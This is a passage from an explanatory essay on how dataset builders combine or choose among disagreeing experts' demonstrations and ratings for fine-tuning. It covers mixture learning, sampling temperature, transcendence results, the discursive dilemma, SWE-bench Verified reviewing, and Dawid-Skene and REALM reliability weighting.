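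| Med-PaLM | A panel of five clinicians; number per answer not stated | The panel removed unsuitable examples; no rule given for conflicting answers |
| OpenAI's 2025 update | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three projects that used demonstrations reports how often two experts wrote conflicting ones. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures, but without knowing how many experts answered each prompt, readers can't tell whether a disagreement could have been detected. Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions during the project, so two InstructGPT demonstrations may follow different rules even if the same contractor wrote both.

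Dataset builders also often omit which rule decided which answer. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guidelines they relied on for each label. It identifies only one earlier project, on detecting antisemitism, that made annotators name the guideline for each item, and it proposes recording the guidelines along with the labels.

The same record would be useful for demonstrations. Suppose psychiatrists note each disclaimer they add because rule 12 requires it. If the company later drops rule 12, it can find every reply that needs rewriting. Researchers who want to know what psychiatrists think about disclaimers can leave those replies out of their count. Without the notes, they would have to count the company's instruction as the psychiatrists' opinion.

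## Averaging: training on every expert's demonstrations

A builder with conflicting demonstrations can train on all of them. This is still a choice about how to resolve the disagreement, because training combines the answers by a fixed rule that follows from the loss function supervised fine-tuning minimises.

### The mixture a model learns

Suppose the builder sends each prompt to one of k experts, picked at random, and expert i gives answer y to prompt x with probability fᵢ(y | x). Over many prompts, the demonstrations then follow the average of the experts' distributions, known as a mixture:

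m(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model gives answer y a probability of q(y | x), its expected loss on the prompt is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the model, which splits into two parts:

−Σ m(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(m) + KL(m ‖ q)

H(m), the entropy of the mixture, measures how varied the experts' answers are and does not depend on the model. KL(m ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture exactly. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) starts from the same result. Both that paper and this derivation assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

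For the three psychiatrists, take only the question of whether a reply includes the disclaimer. A and B always leave it out and C always includes it. If the model includes it with probability q, the expected loss is

−(2/3) log(1 − q) − (1/3) log q

This is lowest at q = 1/3, where it is 0.64. At q = 1/2 it would be 0.69, and at q = 0.05 it would be 1.03, because the model would then give C's replies a very low probability.

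The model therefore includes the disclaimer in one out of three replies to the same message, rather than learning a compromise or the majority view. Two users who send identical messages may, without knowing it, get replies that follow different professional standards.

An ideal model would follow one expert's standard throughout each reply. After writing an opening that only C would write, it would continue as C would, because C is the only likely source of the rest. Real models learn from a limited number of demonstrations on top of their earlier training, so they can mix standards, for example by attaching C's disclaimer to a reply in A's style.

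### What temperature does to a minority standard

Sampling temperature changes these proportions after training. The usual formula, set out in *Power-SMC* (2026), raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so the disclaimer's 1/3 becomes 1/9 and the 2/3 for leaving it out becomes 4/9. After rescaling, the disclaimer has a probability of 1/5.

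| Temperature | Replies with the disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 17 |
| Close to 0 | None |

At low temperatures, the model behaves as if the psychiatrists had taken a majority vote. Developers usually choose a temperature to make output more varied or more predictable, but with this dataset it also determines how often the model follows C's standard. An engineer could change the temperature without knowing that the psychiatrists had disagreed.

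The table treats the disclaimer as a single choice, but a model applies temperature to each token separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which answers are two tokens long and each token is either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. The second is a with probability 0.9 after a and 0.5 after b. At a temperature of 0.5, 30.8% of answers begin with b. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers would reduce that to 21.3%, because the answers beginning with b split their probability evenly between two endings.

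Experts who agree rarely use the same words, so they can also divide their probability among different wordings. Suppose each of the three psychiatrists has a different favourite opening, and only C's leads to a disclaimer. Each opening has a probability of 1/3. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which leaves them equal, so the disclaimer still appears in one reply in three. Close to 0, tiny differences between the probabilities decide which opening the model uses, and C's could win because A and B divide their probability between two openings. The one-in-five figure is correct only if the replies are identical up to the point where the disclaimer would come, or if the model's wording before that point doesn't affect whether it follows.

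### Incidental cues

The shares in a mixture need not be equal, and they need not be the same for every prompt. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the more general formula

m(y | x) = Σ g(i | x) fᵢ(y | x)

where g(i | x) is the probability that prompt x came from the part of the data that expert i answered. Anything in a prompt that helps to predict who answered it can change the model's reply.

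Suppose C takes most of the evening shifts, and people who write in the evening often skip capital letters. If C answered 80% of the prompts without capitals and 20% of the rest, an ideal model would include the disclaimer in 80% of its replies to messages without capitals and in 20% of its other replies. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 94% and 6%. Close to 0, the model always gives a disclaimer to people who skip capitals and never to anyone else, though no psychiatrist thinks capitalization should decide this. An overall count of disclaimers in the file would show only the average, not this pattern.

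Assigning prompts at random prevents this, but it can lower quality. Abreu and colleagues describe "skill selection", in which a model outperforms each of its sources because people write mostly about what they know. With two experts, the model can outperform both only if, on average over the test questions, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have answered it. A builder would therefore want cardiologists to answer most of the questions about hearts. The builder can do both by matching prompts to specialties first and then assigning them at random among the specialists, so that a cardiologist who favours disclaimers gets the same mix of prompts as one who doesn't.

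### How a model can outperform its experts

The strongest argument for pooling everyone's demonstrations is that the model may outperform every expert it imitates. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. They score every answer with a reward and ask when the model's average reward exceeds the best expert's.

At temperature 1, the model never beats the best expert, because its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the mixture's most probable answer would. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in two situations. In one, a single expert usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, several experts each know a different subject and guess at everything else, and the test covers at least two of those subjects.

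An invented example shows how the second situation works. Three experts answer questions with four options, and for any question one of them knows the answer while the other two guess. Each expert is right half the time overall. In the mixture, the correct option has a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/2, and each wrong option has 1/6. At temperature 1 the model is right half the time too, no better than the experts. At 0.5 it is right three quarters of the time, and close to 0 it is always right. (Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas pick the most probable option as the temperature nears 0, and the proofs need only that.)

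They tested the idea on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained small language models on written records from a collection of about a billion games played on the website Lichess, without giving the models the rules. They limited one model to games by players rated up to 1000, another to players rated up to 1300 and a third to players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

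At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put the first model nearer 1450, still far above 1000. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move.

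The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that this relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000 players. Stronger players may share the same gaps in understanding, and voting among them cannot produce a move that none of them would consider. Consistent with this explanation, players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. But it remains a hypothesis, because the datasets also differed in other ways.

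Abreu and colleagues state that these results require the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. They invented a world of fictional people and places and generated texts by simulated experts, each with their own mistaken beliefs about it. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on all their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts were right, and the other 80 gave so many different wrong answers that the right one was still the most common. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level.

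The simulation made errors independent by design. As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer can be one. Doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook would give the same outdated dose, and a low temperature would make the model repeat it every time.

### Why the argument does not extend to values

The chess results are good evidence that pooling can remove mistakes. If three psychiatrists each forget the crisis line in a different tenth of their replies, a model that follows the most common pattern will nearly always include it. Pooling also removes a wrong dose or a misquoted statute, as long as few experts make the same error. Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as "just denoising of errors", not as new abstract reasoning.

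The theory needs a single reward, and experts who disagree about frameworks don't share one. Every chess player wants to win, but A and C want different things from a reply. A model that never adds a disclaimer does nothing wrong by A's standard but fails C's every time. At temperature 1, the model would have satisfied C in a third of its replies. There is therefore no shared scale on which the low-temperature model has outperformed all three psychiatrists.

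Training also treats a rare mistake and a minority standard the same way, because both appear in the data as less common answers. Lowering the temperature removes C's disclaimers just as it removes blunders in chess, however careful and consistent C has been. With so few experts, the result depends on whom the builder happened to hire. If 40% of all psychiatrists shared C's view, a random panel of three would still have a majority for it about 35% of the time, and the model would then always add the disclaimer.

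Even at temperature 1, pooling experts with different aims can produce behavior worse than any single expert's. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies imitation of experts who pursue several goals and weigh them differently. Each expert is efficient, meaning that doing better on one goal would require doing worse on another. The paper's example is a dataset from two drivers, one who prioritizes speed and one who prioritizes safety. A model trained on both drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others, which serves neither aim well.

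They prove that there are tasks on which another way of acting would beat the pooled model on every goal by at least a third of the highest possible score, even if the model had unlimited data. The proof doesn't show that such tasks are common, and it concerns sequences of decisions in which the model chooses afresh at each step. The risk is lower within a single reply, because the model's input includes what it has already written, so it can continue in the same manner. The risk is greater over a long conversation, because a dataset of separate replies to separate prompts contains no example of an expert keeping to one standard throughout.

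Their remedy is to pool demonstrations where the experts acted alike, and to train a separate model for each expert on the situations where they differed. This needs less data than training entirely separate models, because the experts' demonstrations are still combined wherever they agree. But the method detects a conflict only if at least two experts faced the same situation. In a dataset like the one on Islamic ethics described earlier, where at least nine in ten prompts have a single answer, the method would miss most conflicts and pool the conflicting demonstrations.

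### Averaging experts' ratings

Builders also average ratings, for example to decide which model replies are good enough to approve as demonstrations. The usual justification is that random errors cancel out, so that the mean of several ratings is more reliable than any one of them. If a single rating has an intraclass correlation of r, the mean of k ratings has

ICC of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

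Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed least on the boundaries factor, for which r was 0.087. For three raters, the calculation is 0.261 / 1.174 = 0.22, which matches the reported figure.

| Number of raters | ICC of their mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.75 |

It would therefore take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent under Jafari and colleagues' convention. For active listening, where r was 0.295, eight would be enough. The formula assumes that the additional psychiatrists would differ from one another about as much as the first three did.

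An ICC of 0.75 would mean that a different panel of 32 would give the replies similar average scores, though possibly none of the psychiatrists agreed with those scores. On boundaries, A's average was 3.82 and C's was 2.13. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Averaging A's and C's scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which is too low for A and too high for C.

Adding raters would not change this if they fell into the same two camps. With 16 psychiatrists near 4 and 16 near 2, the average would be near 3 and seldom vary by more than about a third of a point between such panels. A builder could mistake that stability for consensus. The average would be a good estimate of the balance of opinion in the profession, but it would not describe a reply that either camp wants.

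Averaging can also mix experts' different views of how two qualities are related. The correlation between scores for empathy and clear boundaries was 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. A model that learned from the averages would pick up a relation between empathy and boundaries that none of the three had used.

Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it affects who bears the risk of the model's errors. Strict boundaries may keep some people from relying too much on an AI but drive away others who have no easy access to a clinician. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor and averaging only where reliability is adequate. This is sensible, though if careless scoring caused a low ICC, the right remedy would be more raters.

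### Equal weight for equal experts

Giving each expert the same share of the data has some support in philosophy. In his 2007 article "Reflection and Disagreement", Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, which holds that people who find that a peer disagrees with them should give both opinions equal weight. A peer is someone they had considered just as likely as themselves to be right if the two ever disagreed. Elga argues that otherwise, people could conclude merely from repeated disagreements that they were better judges than their peers.

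Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, replies that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two doctors see the same test results, which make an infection 20% likely. One doctor reads them correctly, while the other misreads them and puts the chance at 80%. If both moved to 50%, the doctor who reasoned well would have to give up a correct estimate, and how well each doctor reasoned would make no difference. Kelly holds that the doctors should consider the test results as well as their disagreement.

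A dataset builder is a third party to the disagreement. Elga's argument fits a builder who has no medical knowledge and no reason to trust one doctor more than the other. Kelly's reply matters once someone can check the doctors' reasoning. If a reviewer can see that the second doctor misread the results, a builder who trains on both answers is ignoring a known mistake.

Elga applies the equal-weight view only to peers, which matters for framework disagreement. He discusses two friends on opposite sides of the abortion debate who also disagree about many related moral questions. Each therefore has reason to think the other unreliable on the whole subject, so they are not peers in his sense, and the view does not tell them to meet halfway. A and C may be in much the same position on how an AI should present itself. A builder might still give them equal shares to be fair to both, which is a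 different reason from getting closer to the truth.

Even where the equal-weight view applies, it supports being unsure, not training on both answers. A builder who thinks two conflicting doses are equally likely to be right should want a demonstration that expresses that doubt or tells the user to check with a pharmacist. If half the demonstrations confidently give one dose and half confidently give the other, the model learns to be confident every time, even though at least one of the doses is wrong.

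### Three lawyers and a contradiction

A builder might instead divide each expert's answer into points, take a majority vote on each point and write a single demonstration from the results. That demonstration can contradict itself even if every expert is consistent, as happened with the three ethicists earlier. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts with several judges, and it is now often called the discursive dilemma.

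Suppose three lawyers advising on a case agree that a supplier has to pay damages only if there was a valid contract and the supplier breached it.

| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Third lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a demonstration built from the last row, the client would read that the contract was valid, that the supplier breached it and that the supplier is not liable. A model trained on many such answers would learn that legal conclusions need not follow from the reasons given for them. The pattern is not especially rare. If each lawyer decided each of the first two questions by tossing a coin, it would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time.

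The builder can avoid the contradiction in two simple ways, but they give opposite advice. If the lawyers vote on the two conditions and the builder derives the conclusion from the results, the advice is that the supplier is liable, even though two of the three lawyers think otherwise. If they vote only on the conclusion, the advice is that the supplier is not liable. Only the first method can give a client an explanation, because neither reason for finding the supplier not liable has majority support.

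A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can give complete and consistent results in every case while meeting three reasonable requirements: it must accept any consistent set of opinions from the experts, treat all the experts alike, and decide every question by the same rule. Voting only on the two conditions breaks the third requirement, because it decides the conclusion by a different rule than it uses for the conditions.

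Training on the three complete answers avoids the contradiction within any one reply, at least for an ideal model. Once it has written that there was a contract and a breach, only the first lawyer's answer fits, so it concludes that the supplier is liable. But its conclusion can now depend on the order in which it answers. At a temperature close to 0, a model that begins with its conclusion will write that the supplier is not liable, since two of the three lawyers said so. If it begins with the contract instead, it will write that the contract was valid, which leaves the first two lawyers' answers equally likely, and its conclusion will depend on how that tie is broken.

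The contradiction returns if users ask about the points separately. If the training data contain each lawyer's answers to three separate prompts, a low-temperature model will give one user the answer that the contract was valid, a second that the supplier breached it, and a third that the supplier owes nothing. Each answer matches the majority of the lawyers, but a user who asked all three questions in separate conversations could reasonably complain that the answers are inconsistent.

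### Letting the strictest judgement win

A fixed rule can also let the most severe expert decide, instead of following the average or the majority. OpenAI used such a rule for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for testing AI models, drawn from the larger benchmark SWE-bench. Each problem describes a fault in real software and comes with hidden tests that a correct repair should pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each. They gave each problem scores from 0 to 3 for how unclear its description was and for whether its tests would reject valid repairs, with 2 or more meaning a severe flaw. OpenAI kept the highest of the three reviewers' scores, so one reviewer could remove a problem that the other two had approved.

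This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose the rule because reviewers can easily overlook a flaw, and it acknowledged that the filtering was probably overzealous. If three reviewers work independently and each notices a given flaw 70% of the time, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if each also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound problems, the rule throws away 27% of them. Losing some good problems is acceptable for a test that needs only 500.

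The strict rule still let many flaws through. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, making up at least 16% of the full benchmark. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Unlike the original reviewers, the auditors knew that a strong model had struggled with every problem they reviewed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, so high scores partly reflected memory.

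OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This time five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they referred disagreements for further investigation instead of defaulting to the strictest label.

These are test problems, and the reviewers were looking for defects. If a builder applied the same rule to demonstrations, the strictest expert would decide what stayed in the dataset. Suppose a builder dropped every reply that any of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists scored 2 or lower on boundaries. C's scores alone would remove 92% of the replies, including many that A rated 4. Most of the remaining replies would be ones that C accepted, so the model would learn to add a disclaimer almost every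 time.

If more than one expert had a strict rule, every reply could be rejected. For example, if B rejected replies with disclaimers as too cold and C rejected replies without them, the dataset would have no example of how to answer a person who feels hopeless. The model would still have to answer such people, using whatever it had learned elsewhere.

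## Selection: choosing, weighting or dropping experts

A builder who does not want a mixture of standards can give some experts' answers more weight than others', or drop some experts or cases. This can make a dataset more consistent and more accurate if the builder favours the right experts. But builders usually hire experts because nobody on the team can judge the answers, so it is hard to tell which experts are the right ones.

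### Choosing between experts without sharing their expertise

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a person without the relevant knowledge can have good reason to trust one of two experts who contradict each other. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the person could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' assessments of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

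A novice usually cannot check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since people can be coached in them. A dataset builder could have Psychiatrists A and C exchange written comments on each other's replies, which would reduce the advantage of polish. The exchange might show that one has overlooked a study. If they disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, each may answer every point the other makes.

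Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose a doctor calls a dose safe 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is not. If the builder starts out at 50%, the doctor's approval raises the probability that the dose is safe to 80%. A second doctor's approval then multiplies the odds by

P(second approves | first approves, dose safe) / P(second approves | first approves, dose unsafe)

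If the second doctor is equally accurate and works independently, this ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 94%. If the second doctor always repeats what the first one says, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that agreement from a follower who sometimes disagrees also adds no evidence if the follower is just as likely to agree when the first doctor is wrong as when the first doctor is right. Ten psychiatrists from one training programme may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent psychiatrists.

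David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could count as evidence if, for example, the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. Whether Goldman or Coady is right, a builder should find out where experts trained before treating a majority as strong evidence.

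Credentials have the same problem. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because an authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers fundamental. Credentials help a builder exclude impostors, but all three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' experiment were certified, so the builder cannot use certification to choose between A and C.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A builder can ask experts about their funding and employers. But the builder has interests too, and may be most convinced by the expert whose advice suits the product.

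Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of which expert to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check on the day whether the prediction was right. A builder can similarly test candidates on old cases whose outcomes are known. This works for doses, diagnoses and code, but much less well for the disclaimer, because the psychiatrists differ over how much risk is acceptable.

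Goldman's typical novice is a juror, who cannot investigate the witnesses. A dataset builder has more options, such as giving every candidate the same prompts. OpenAI did something similar when it screened contractors for InstructGPT, but it compared their answers with its own researchers' opinions, which tests agreement with the employer more than expertise.

### Who counts as an expert

A builder decides who counts as an expert before choosing between experts. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, fewer false ones, and the skill to answer new questions about it. *Experts*, a later work with the same main title as Goldman's, describes a more recent account that defines an expert as someone who can help laypeople understand or find things out. The two accounts can favour different people. For example, a researcher who knows the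 literature on suicide may write worse replies to a desperate person than a volunteer with ten years on a crisis line.

Machine-learning researchers often don't define what makes someone an expert. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications that had terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles and were about building machine-learning systems. They found no explicit definition in 51, and in 29 they could not even infer one. One publication's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The review may understate how often definitions are missing, because authors who put expertise in a title have more reason than most to define it.

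Where researchers gave or implied a criterion for expertise, it was usually a profession, a qualification or time spent in the field, but other knowledge can matter as much. Díaz and Smith describe a study in which social work students and members of a local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details about gangs that the students missed, even though the students had formal training and the community members had also trained them for the task. If the dataset's builder had admitted only people with formal training, the students' labels would have been the expert labels, and nobody would have noticed that they missed those details.

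Experts in these projects also had little say over the goal. Díaz and Smith counted four instances in which experts helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it, compared with 44 in which they helped collect data. Experts who only supply answers have no good opportunity to object that the question is wrong.

### Eleven consultants and their models

A model trained on a chosen expert's labels can reproduce that expert's habits on cases the expert never saw. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues built a separate model from the labels of each of 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. The consultants had all graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six figures, including heart rate, blood pressure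 and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records were from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half were from the hour before a patient died. The models' grades agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.255 and a range of −0.01 to 0.48 for individual pairs. The consultants had disagreed to a similar extent about the original 60 patients. Other kinds of classifier gave comparable results.

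These were small statistical classifiers, not language models, and they learned from grades instead of written answers. Still, they differed in how they graded patients who were about to be discharged. The model based on consultant C10 gave these patients an A least often, while those based on C2 and C4 did so most often. A hospital that picked one of these consultants to train its system would also be choosing, perhaps without noticing, how cautious the system is about discharging patients.

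Sylolypavan and colleagues tested two ways of combining the consultants' judgments. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 had an F1 score of 0.254 on the Bern records. A model trained on a vote among only the most "learnable" consultants scored 0.438, better than almost all the individual consultants' models.

A consultant is learnable if a model can predict the consultant's own grades. The researchers split each consultant's 60 graded records into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and the selective vote included only consultants whose models scored above 0.7. The reasoning is that someone who applies the same rules every time is easier to predict than someone who grades erratically.

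Learnability makes sense as a way to find slips, but it also favours experts who follow simple rules. A consultant who weighs six figures in subtle ways may be hard to predict from 60 examples, even if the consultant's judgements are excellent. Rater C, by contrast, gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, so a program that always answered 2 would predict C almost perfectly. C would probably be the most learnable of the three psychiatrists by this measure, but that wouldn't show whether C's rule is a good one.

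The improvement from 0.254 to 0.438 is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 60 records, a learnability score of 0.7 has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so luck probably affected who passed the cutoff. The scoring method is a bigger problem. It accepted only A for patients who were discharged and only E for those who died, so B, C and D were always counted as wrong. The F1 score in this test equals the share of patients classified correctly, so choosing between A and E by coin toss would have scored about 0.5, higher than either model.

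A consultant can reasonably grade a patient B an hour before discharge, so the test favoured consultants who used the extreme grades freely. Sylolypavan and colleagues single out three consultants, C2, C4 and C8, as highly learnable, and two of them had the models that most often gave an A to patients about to leave. The selective vote may have done better mainly because it produced more A's.

A second test supports this suspicion. The researchers averaged each model's grades over the five hours before discharge or death, and tried different cutoffs for turning the average into a prediction. With strict cutoffs, more learnable consultants tended to have better models (a correlation of 0.64). With looser cutoffs, they tended to have worse ones (−0.51), and the selective vote did only slightly better than the full vote.

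Consultants can be learnable and still disagree. C2 and C8 were both easy to predict, but their models agreed at a kappa of only 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues say that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that a majority vote can lose them even when it includes only the most learnable consultants.

### Nine lawyers and their models

An earlier study of lawyers found much higher agreement. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty (2019) asked nine legal professionals at their company, Kira Systems, to find passages on five topics in 50 contracts. One topic was change of control, which concerns what happens to a contract if someone buys a company that signed it. Four of the nine had substantial experience of this kind of review. The researchers trained a model for each lawyer and topic and ran the models on 20 new documents.

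| Pair compared | Kappa between lawyers | Kappa between their models |
|---|---|---|
| Two less experienced | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| One more and one less experienced | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Two more experienced | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The models disagreed about as much as the lawyers did. Experience made little difference, so a dataset builder who had paid extra for the four most experienced lawyers would have gained little consistency on this task. Experience could matter more in advising clients than in finding a clause.

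The models did not fully reproduce the lawyers' judgments, however. Two of the lawyers also reviewed the 20 new documents, and their kappas with their own models were 0.56 and 0.67. On average, models built from different lawyers agreed with each other more than that. Some of the agreement between the models may therefore come from simplifications introduced by their shared learning method rather than from the lawyers.

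Kappa in this study counts any overlap between two highlighted passages as agreement, so it misses differences in how much text each lawyer selects. On one topic, the number of passages each lawyer highlighted in the same contracts ranged from 37 to 83. Roegiest and McNulty note that a senior lawyer may want short extracts while a junior one may find the surrounding context useful. They also call their figures optimistic, because everyone already knew the company's definitions of the topics. Lawyers from nine different firms would probably have disagreed more, and so would models trained on their highlights.

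### Weighting experts by estimated reliability

A builder can keep everyone's answers but give more weight to experts who seem to make fewer mistakes. The classic method, from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. It alternates between using the estimated error rates to work out the probable right answers and using those answers to update the error rates. Dawid and Skene applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients.

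For the first question, the method works out a weight for every possible answer k to a case. In the form that the manual for the statistical software Stan gives,

weight of k = P(k) × P(first expert's answer | k is true) × P(second expert's answer | k is true) × …

The probability of k is its weight divided by the sum of the weights for all possible answers.

In an invented example, three doctors each judge whether 20 patients are fit for surgery. They all agree on 12 patients. On the other eight, one doctor disagrees with the other two: Doctor 3 five times, Doctor 2 twice and Doctor 1 once. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that both answers are equally common and that each doctor has a single accuracy rate. The full method estimates how common each answer is and gives each doctor separate error rates for fit and unfit patients.

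The first step is to treat the majority answer as correct. Doctor 1 is then right on 19 of the 20 patients, Doctor 2 on 18 and Doctor 3 on 15, which gives accuracies of 95%, 90% and 75%.

Next, the method uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer. For the patient on whom Doctor 1 disagreed with the other two, Doctor 2's opinion multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 0.90/0.10 = 9 and Doctor 3's multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3. Doctor 1's opinion divides them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds are 27/19, so the majority answer has a probability of 59%.

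The method then re-estimates the doctors' accuracies, now counting this case as 0.59 of a mistake by Doctor 1 and 0.41 of a mistake by each of the other two. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

| Round | Doctor 1's accuracy | Doctor 2's accuracy | Doctor 3's accuracy | Chance that Doctors 2 and 3 are right against Doctor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 59% |
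| 2 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 47% |
| Final | 98.3% | 86.2% | 70.7% | 21% |

By the third round, Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they call "slow but sure", chooses Doctor 1's answer over the one the other two share, which a majority vote could never do. This is sensible if the doctors differ only in how often they make mistakes, because Doctor 1 agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other. But twenty patients are too few to rely on, and changing a single answer could alter the outcome.

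The method assumes that every case has one true answer and that experts differ only in how often they miss it, which causes problems in a framework disagreement. Suppose the three psychiatrists answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what a reply should contain. On 80 factual questions, such as whether a dose is safe, all three are right. On the other 20, about whether a reply needs a disclaimer, A and B say no and C says yes. The method estimates an error rate of 0% for A and B and 20% for C.

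C would then have less influence on questions about doses as well, despite never getting one wrong. If the builder hired two more psychiatrists who shared C's view, the same calculation would rate C as never wrong and A and B as unreliable. A builder could limit the damage by estimating reliability separately for facts and for disclaimers. C's weight on doses would recover, but the method would still treat C's view of disclaimers as an error.

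Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), which presents software for fitting such models, covers some that assume all raters perform alike and others that treat each rater as a draw from a larger population. It also discusses erratic raters and antagonistic ones, who deliberately choose an answer that most others don't favour. A table of answers doesn't show anyone's reasons, so an expert who dissents on principle can look like an antagonistic rater.

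The multiplication in the formula also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Goldman emphasises this condition. If A and B trained under the same supervisor, the method counts their shared opinion twice and treats it as evidence that both are reliable.

### Learning reliability while training the model

Dawid and Skene's method needs several answers to the same question, and most demonstration datasets have one answer per prompt. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating annotators' reliability during fine-tuning. They treat each label as coming from the model's own prediction with probability β and from a random guess otherwise:

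P(label) = β × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible answers, and β is the annotator's expertise, which the method learns along with the rest of the model. If an annotator's labels repeatedly conflict with patterns the model has found elsewhere, β falls and those labels have less effect.

The formula also reduces the influence of labels that the model considers improbable. Suppose a question has four options and an annotator has a β of 0.9. If the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 25%, the label changes the model 90% as much as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. If the model gives it 1%, the label has only 26% of its ordinary effect. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model most when a label is improbable, but this method discounts such labels as possible mistakes, even when they come from a trusted annotator. An expert hired to correct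 something the model has wrong would therefore have a harder time doing so.

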